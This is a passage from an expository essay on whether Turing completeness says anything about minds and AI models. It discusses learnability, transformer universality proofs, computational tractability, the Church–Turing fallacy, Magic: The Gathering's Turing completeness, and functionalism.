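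However, the theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because Gold also showed that a learner can succeed with very large families of functions, such as all those that a program can compute in polynomial time. A computer can list programs with built-in time limits that together compute every function in this family. The learner always guesses the first program on the list that fits the data so far. Each wrong program eventually gives a wrong value and is ruled out, so the learner reaches a correct one and keeps it. The method fails for the computable functions as a whole because no computer can list programs for all of them without also listing some that run forever on certain inputs.

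People also learn by being told. A child who hears the rule for carrying does not have to infer it from thousands of sums. If learning includes following new instructions, a universal machine can learn anything computable, because somebody can put any program on its tape. On this reading, Hassabis's sentence is true of a person with endless paper, but it adds nothing to saying that the person is Turing complete with external memory.

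Hassabis also made his claim about foundation models, and the gap between what they can compute in principle and what they learn is just as wide. Most of these models are transformers, networks that produce text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the text so far, up to a maximum length called the context window. In 2025 Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that a transformer of fixed size, whose numbers have a fixed number of digits, can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. Earlier proofs had needed either numbers with ever more digits, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's proof, or larger networks for longer inputs. In Li and Wang's proof the window serves as the tape, and a transformer with a window of a given length can do essentially what a Turing machine can do with a tape of that length. Also in 2025, Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues published a proof that a single transformer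 can compute every computable function, given a different prompt for each. Another proof from that year, by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues, covers softmax attention, the smooth weighting of earlier text that real models use, but for arbitrary strings it needs a particular way of marking how far apart the symbols are. All three papers prove that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training on ordinary text would produce them. A model with a fixed context window and no outside storage is also only a finite-state machine.

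### Slow people and hard problems

LeCun's main complaint was about efficiency. He compared a person with endless paper to a neural network with a single hidden layer, which may need an impractical number of units to approximate a function. Logic circuits can have the same problem. Suppose a two-layer circuit reports whether an odd number of its 30 inputs are on by checking separately for each combination with an odd number on. It needs 536,870,912 gates in its first layer. A chain of 29 gates, each reporting whether its two inputs differ, can do the same job.

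The comparison is unfair to the clerk, who can work like the chain, reading the 30 digits one at a time, keeping track of odd or even, and finishing in 30 steps. A person following a good algorithm needs about as many steps as a machine following the same one, but is much slower at each step.

A person running a program by hand is much slower than a computer. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that people process information in their behaviour at about ten bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion. At ten bits per second, reading a one-megabyte chess program would take more than nine days. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. This would take 18 seconds for a computer that examines 100 million positions a second and 58 years for a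 clerk who examines one a second.

This explains why people lose to a $30 chess gadget, LeCun's example in his conversation with Manyika. Losing to it does not show that the gadget can solve a kind of problem that a person with paper cannot. Hassabis similarly noted that Magnus Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move, but found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

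Another kind of inefficiency affects computers as well as people. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, so a clerk who checks one a second needs about 50 hours. In the same time, a computer that checks a billion a second can check every route through 18 cities, but 25 cities would take it almost ten million years. There are much better methods than checking every route, but nobody has found one that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

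LeCun and Manyika discuss the General Problem Solver, an early program that ran into this difficulty. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote it in the 1950s, and it was meant to solve any problem whose solutions a computer could recognise, by searching for one. The search usually took far too long. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same observation about planning, whose worst cases quickly become unmanageable, and conclude that there is no reason to expect a system to run efficiently if it must cope with every possible environment.

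In cognitive science, the idea that such problems place limits on the mind is called the *tractable cognition thesis*. Iris van Rooij, who set it out in 2008, argued that a theory of a human ability is implausible if it requires a calculation people could not finish in a realistic time. A theory of vision, for instance, should not require the viewer to compare every possible interpretation of a scene. Many researchers took "realistic" to mean polynomial time. Van Rooij thought this too strict, because a problem can be hard in general but easy when one particular quantity is small.

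Suppose a host has to remove at most five names from a list of 1,000 guests so that no two remaining guests have quarrelled. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five names. But the host can start with any pair who have quarrelled, since at least one of them must go. The host tries removing each in turn, finds another quarrelling pair among the remaining guests, and repeats the process. After five removals there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities to check. Each extra removal doubles the work, but a longer guest list only makes each check proportionally longer. If hosts rarely need to remove more than a few people, they can usually solve the problem, even though its general form is as hard as the travelling salesman problem.

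The thesis is compatible with Turing completeness. Van Rooij was asking which functions explain abilities that people exercise quickly, such as seeing and understanding speech, whereas a Turing complete system only has to be able to compute a function eventually. The clerk who starts on 25 cities is following the rules correctly, and given enough time and enough successors, the calculation would be finished.

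Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a finite supply of energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks will have almost no energy for each, even if none of the tasks is difficult. They base this partly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a learner has seen a function's answers for three of the four possible pairs of bits. Two functions fit those answers, one giving 0 for the fourth pair and the other giving 1, so any guess is right half the time on average. A method can do better only if some functions are more likely than others, and a method suited to the likely ones will do worse on the rest.

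This is a good argument against preparing for every task in advance, but a universal machine doesn't do that. It receives one program at a time, and being able to run a chess program doesn't make a laptop worse at spreadsheets. The trade-off arises when skills have to share the same storage and processing. In neural networks, training on one task can worsen performance on another, and a brain that stores its skills in the strengths of its synapses may have the same problem. A person who masters chess by practice would then face this trade-off, while a clerk who follows a chess program written on paper doesn't have to store the program in their brain.

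## What Turing completeness would show about the mind

If the brain is Turing complete, it can do everything a Turing machine can do. It doesn't follow that a Turing machine can do everything the brain does, although people often infer this. That claim could be true even if the brain were not Turing complete.

| | Some Turing machine can do whatever the system does | No Turing machine can |
|---|---|---|
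| Turing complete | a laptop with an endless row of drives | Turing's oracle machine |
| Not Turing complete | the seven-state machine that divides by 7 | Copeland's charge comparer |

Turing described the oracle machine in his doctoral dissertation. It is an ordinary Turing machine with an added oracle, which solves problems that no Turing machine can, such as determining whether any given program halts. He did not specify how the oracle works. Copeland's device is also imaginary. It subtracts one electric charge from another and prints 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It can do nothing else, but no Turing machine can match it, because the first million digits of two numbers don't determine whether the numbers differ further on. Noise would stop any real version from working.

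People's ability to follow rules on paper supports only the lower limit. One argument for the upper limit is that noise leaves the brain with finitely many distinguishable states, so a large enough look-up table could reproduce its behaviour. Copeland accepts this for any discrete machine with a fixed limit on its number of states, but points out that running the machine may be the only way to fill in the table. Anyone who sets the brain's limits aside in order to call it Turing complete up to memory limits also cannot use this argument, because without those limits no finite table is enough.

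### Searle's Primal Story

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle retells the reasoning that he thinks made it so attractive to regard the brain as a computer. He calls it the "Primal Story" and traces it back to Turing's 1950 paper. It runs roughly as follows:

1. For every algorithm, there is a Turing machine that carries it out.
2. A universal Turing machine can simulate all the others, so it can carry out every algorithm.
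3. Some human abilities are algorithmic. A person can do long division step by step, and a computer can follow the same steps.
4. Perhaps the brain also follows algorithms when we see something or understand a sentence, although we are not aware of them.
5. If so, the brain may be a universal Turing machine. Researchers can look for its programs by writing programs that behave as people do and then checking whether people's internal processes are the same.

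The first two steps are sound if an algorithm is a method that a clerk could follow. The move from long division to seeing is the weak point. Long division shows that a person can follow an algorithm, but its rules don't cover how the person recognises a 7 or moves the pencil. The brain may use algorithms for those things too, but that is a hypothesis about the brain that the results about Turing machines don't support. The last step also goes too far, because a brain that ran one algorithm for seeing and another for understanding speech wouldn't need the ability to run every algorithm.

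Searle's best-known objection is the Chinese Room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows the steps of a program for understanding Chinese and still doesn't understand a word. Like Turing's clerk, this person can run any program given enough paper and time. Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and paper would understand Chinese, much as the person and the paper can be strictly Turing complete only together.

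### What the Church–Turing thesis leaves open

Copeland coined the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that the work of Church and Turing shows that the mind is computational, or at least that a Turing machine can simulate it. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, gives an example from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a digital computer with enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed" function. The halting function is a counterexample, because its rule is exact (1 if the program halts, 0 if it doesn't) but no Turing machine can compute it. In a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes his astonishment at finding the mistake in his own encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence.

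Searle makes a related mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Although he denies that the mind is a program, he thinks it trivial that a computer can simulate the brain, because by "Church's thesis" a computer can simulate anything someone can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. But Church and Turing argued only about what a human clerk can calculate by rote, so their thesis doesn't show that a computer can simulate neurons.

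According to the encyclopedia, it is an open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. The answer depends on the laws of physics. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation can start from computable conditions and still develop in an uncomputable way. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

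Even a successful simulation would not show that the brain is a computer. Computers simulate the weather, but that does not show that storms compute. Piccinini makes the same point about two physical versions of the Church–Turing thesis. The bold version is that everything a physical system does is Turing-computable. A truly random process would refute it, and even if it were true, it would apply to stomachs as well as brains, so it could not explain what is special about minds. The modest version covers only systems that compute, so it cannot be applied to the brain until someone shows that the brain computes.

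Allen Newell, co-author of the General Problem Solver, argued that a universal system can become any other system, given the right instructions, and can therefore become an intelligent one. Copeland replies that a universal machine can imitate any other *Turing machine*, so Newell also needs the premise that a Turing machine can produce intelligence. That premise is the upper limit, and the evidence for it does not come from universality. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the success of computers at some learning, reasoning and language tasks, and the usefulness of computational models in psychology and neuroscience.

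The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a theory can't explain intelligence by intelligent parts, so its smallest parts must do only what "any fool can do". Church and Turing analysed tasks of this sort, so he concluded that a Turing machine should be able to do whatever a good theory of the mind describes. Copeland replies that a part can be mindless without following step-by-step instructions. Two electric charges add together without any intelligence, but if charge varies continuously, no Turing machine can add every pair of charges. Piccinini accepts Dennett's conclusion for theories that explain behaviour by procedures, and adds that a theory may use other mechanisms. Dennett is right that the parts must be simple, but it doesn't follow that they must be steps in an algorithm.

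### Magic: The Gathering

Turing completeness can't be what makes something a mind, because the card game Magic: The Gathering has it. Two players fight an imaginary battle with cards that represent spells and creatures. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes how to set up a game so that it carries out the steps of any chosen Turing machine, and the first player wins if and only if that machine halts. The setup works with tournament-legal decks and doesn't depend on luck or hidden cards.

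The game runs a universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols. Creature tokens represent the squares of the tape. A token's creature type represents the symbol, and its toughness (how much damage it can survive) represents its distance from the head. After setup, neither player has any choices, so they apply the cards like clerks following a rule table. Even so, no general method can predict who will win. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) adapts this machine to games in which a player also chooses numbers, and *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) extends the result to a newer card game.

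Nobody would say the cards have thoughts or feelings because the game is Turing complete. Someone who believes that running the right program is enough for a mind might say that the game would have one if it ran that program. But a simpler game that could run only that program would have an equally good claim to a mind, so the ability to run other programs would be irrelevant.

A mind doesn't need Turing completeness either. No finite object is strictly Turing complete, so if minds required that, nobody would have one. Minds don't need it in the weaker senses, because a baby feels hunger and pain but can't follow a rule table, with or without paper.

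### Functionalism without a tape

The *computational theory of mind*, the family of views on which the mind is a computing system, doesn't require Turing completeness. Its link with Turing machines runs through functionalism, the theory that Kripke attacked, which defines mental states by what they do. The philosopher Ned Block, in *What is functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s:

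| State | Answer on receiving a 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S2 | "Even" | S1 |

A machine is in state S1 if a 1 would make it output "Odd" and move to a second state, where another 1 would make it output "Even" and move back. The machine needs only these two states and no tape. This description defines S1 completely without mentioning gears or transistors. Functionalists want to define pain in the same way, by what causes it, what it causes and how it affects other mental states.

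Putnam's early version of functionalism didn't have a tape either. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) treats an organism as a *probabilistic automaton* with a finite list of states. For each state and combination of sensory inputs, a table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the organism's movements. Sense organs and muscles take the place of the tape. On this account, an organism that can feel pain must have a table of the right kind, with something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that signal damage.

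Putnam's main argument was that very different animals can feel pain. Anyone who identifies pain with a chemical state of the brain has to find the same state in mammals, reptiles and octopuses, but different bodies could share the relevant part of a machine table. He admitted that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so his theory depends on which table an organism has. He later rejected functionalism, partly because of his argument about the rock.

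Some versions of the computational theory do assume an unlimited capacity. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the mind works on language-like symbols and has no fixed limit in principle. But a capacity can be unlimited without being universal. The Turing machine that crosses off brackets can handle any depth of nesting, though it can only check brackets.

Maley points out that computing doesn't require universality either. One of his examples is a moth that hears bats. Its neurons fire faster as a bat's call gets louder, so their firing rate represents how close the bat is. At a low rate the moth steers away, and at a high rate it folds its wings or makes other sudden moves. This passes his test for computation because the moth's nervous system responds to the firing rate itself.

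### Same function, different organisation

Searle objects that whether something is a computer depends on how an observer chooses to describe it. He argues that, by the textbook definition, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same form as the program. Chalmers replies in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) that a system implements a computation only if its causes and effects mirror the computation's structure, so that each state, even one that never occurs, would reliably lead to the right next one. For a machine with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, that means at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions, and there is no reason to think a wall meets them.

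Chalmers describes such machines as *combinatorial-state automata*. Each one's state is a list of values, one for each part, and its rules specify how each part's next value depends on the rest. He allows infinite lists, but thinks cognitive science will never need a Turing machine with more than 10²⁰⁰ squares of tape. A machine with limited tape is not Turing complete.

Every finite automaton of this kind behaves the same as some ordinary finite-state machine, but the two can be organised differently. Suppose a device has to flash on every sixth tick of a clock. It could have a single dial with six positions, or it could have two dials, one with two positions and one with three, that both advance at each tick, and flash when both are back at the start. The two designs flash on the same ticks, but only the second has separate parts, one of which could be jammed while the other kept turning.

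Chalmers believes that a mind depends on this kind of organisation and not on the material, so a silicon system with the same organisation as a brain would have the same mental life. A system that computed the same functions in some other way might not. For example, an enormous look-up table could give a person's answers in every conversation up to some length, with almost none of the brain's organisation. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes *simulation*, which produces the same results by any method, from *emulation*, which also follows the same procedure, perhaps down to the same internal states. Turing completeness only guarantees that a system could compute the brain's functions, if they are computable. On a view like Chalmers's, whether the system would be conscious depends on how it computed them.

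It is unclear how closely the organisation would have to match. Curtis Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that Chalmers's automata are too powerful, because one of them can do any computation in a single step. Miłkowski (2011) argues that timing matters for explaining the mind, although the theory of computability ignores it. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, add that interaction with the world matters too. A Turing machine receives all its input before it starts, while a person has to respond to events as they happen. They mention a computer that recognises a double click by measuring the time between clicks. Timing and interaction don't enlarge the set of functions a system can compute, but a clerk who worked through a description of a brain by hand would not reproduce the brain's timing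 or its interaction with the world.

Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, rejects Chalmers's view, arguing that a computer can simulate the causal structure of thinking but can't have that structure merely by computing. He suspects that feeling depends on the physical dynamics, but adds that even a correct account of them would not explain why we feel anything. On this view, a computer could reproduce everything a person says without feeling anything, whether or not it was Turing complete.
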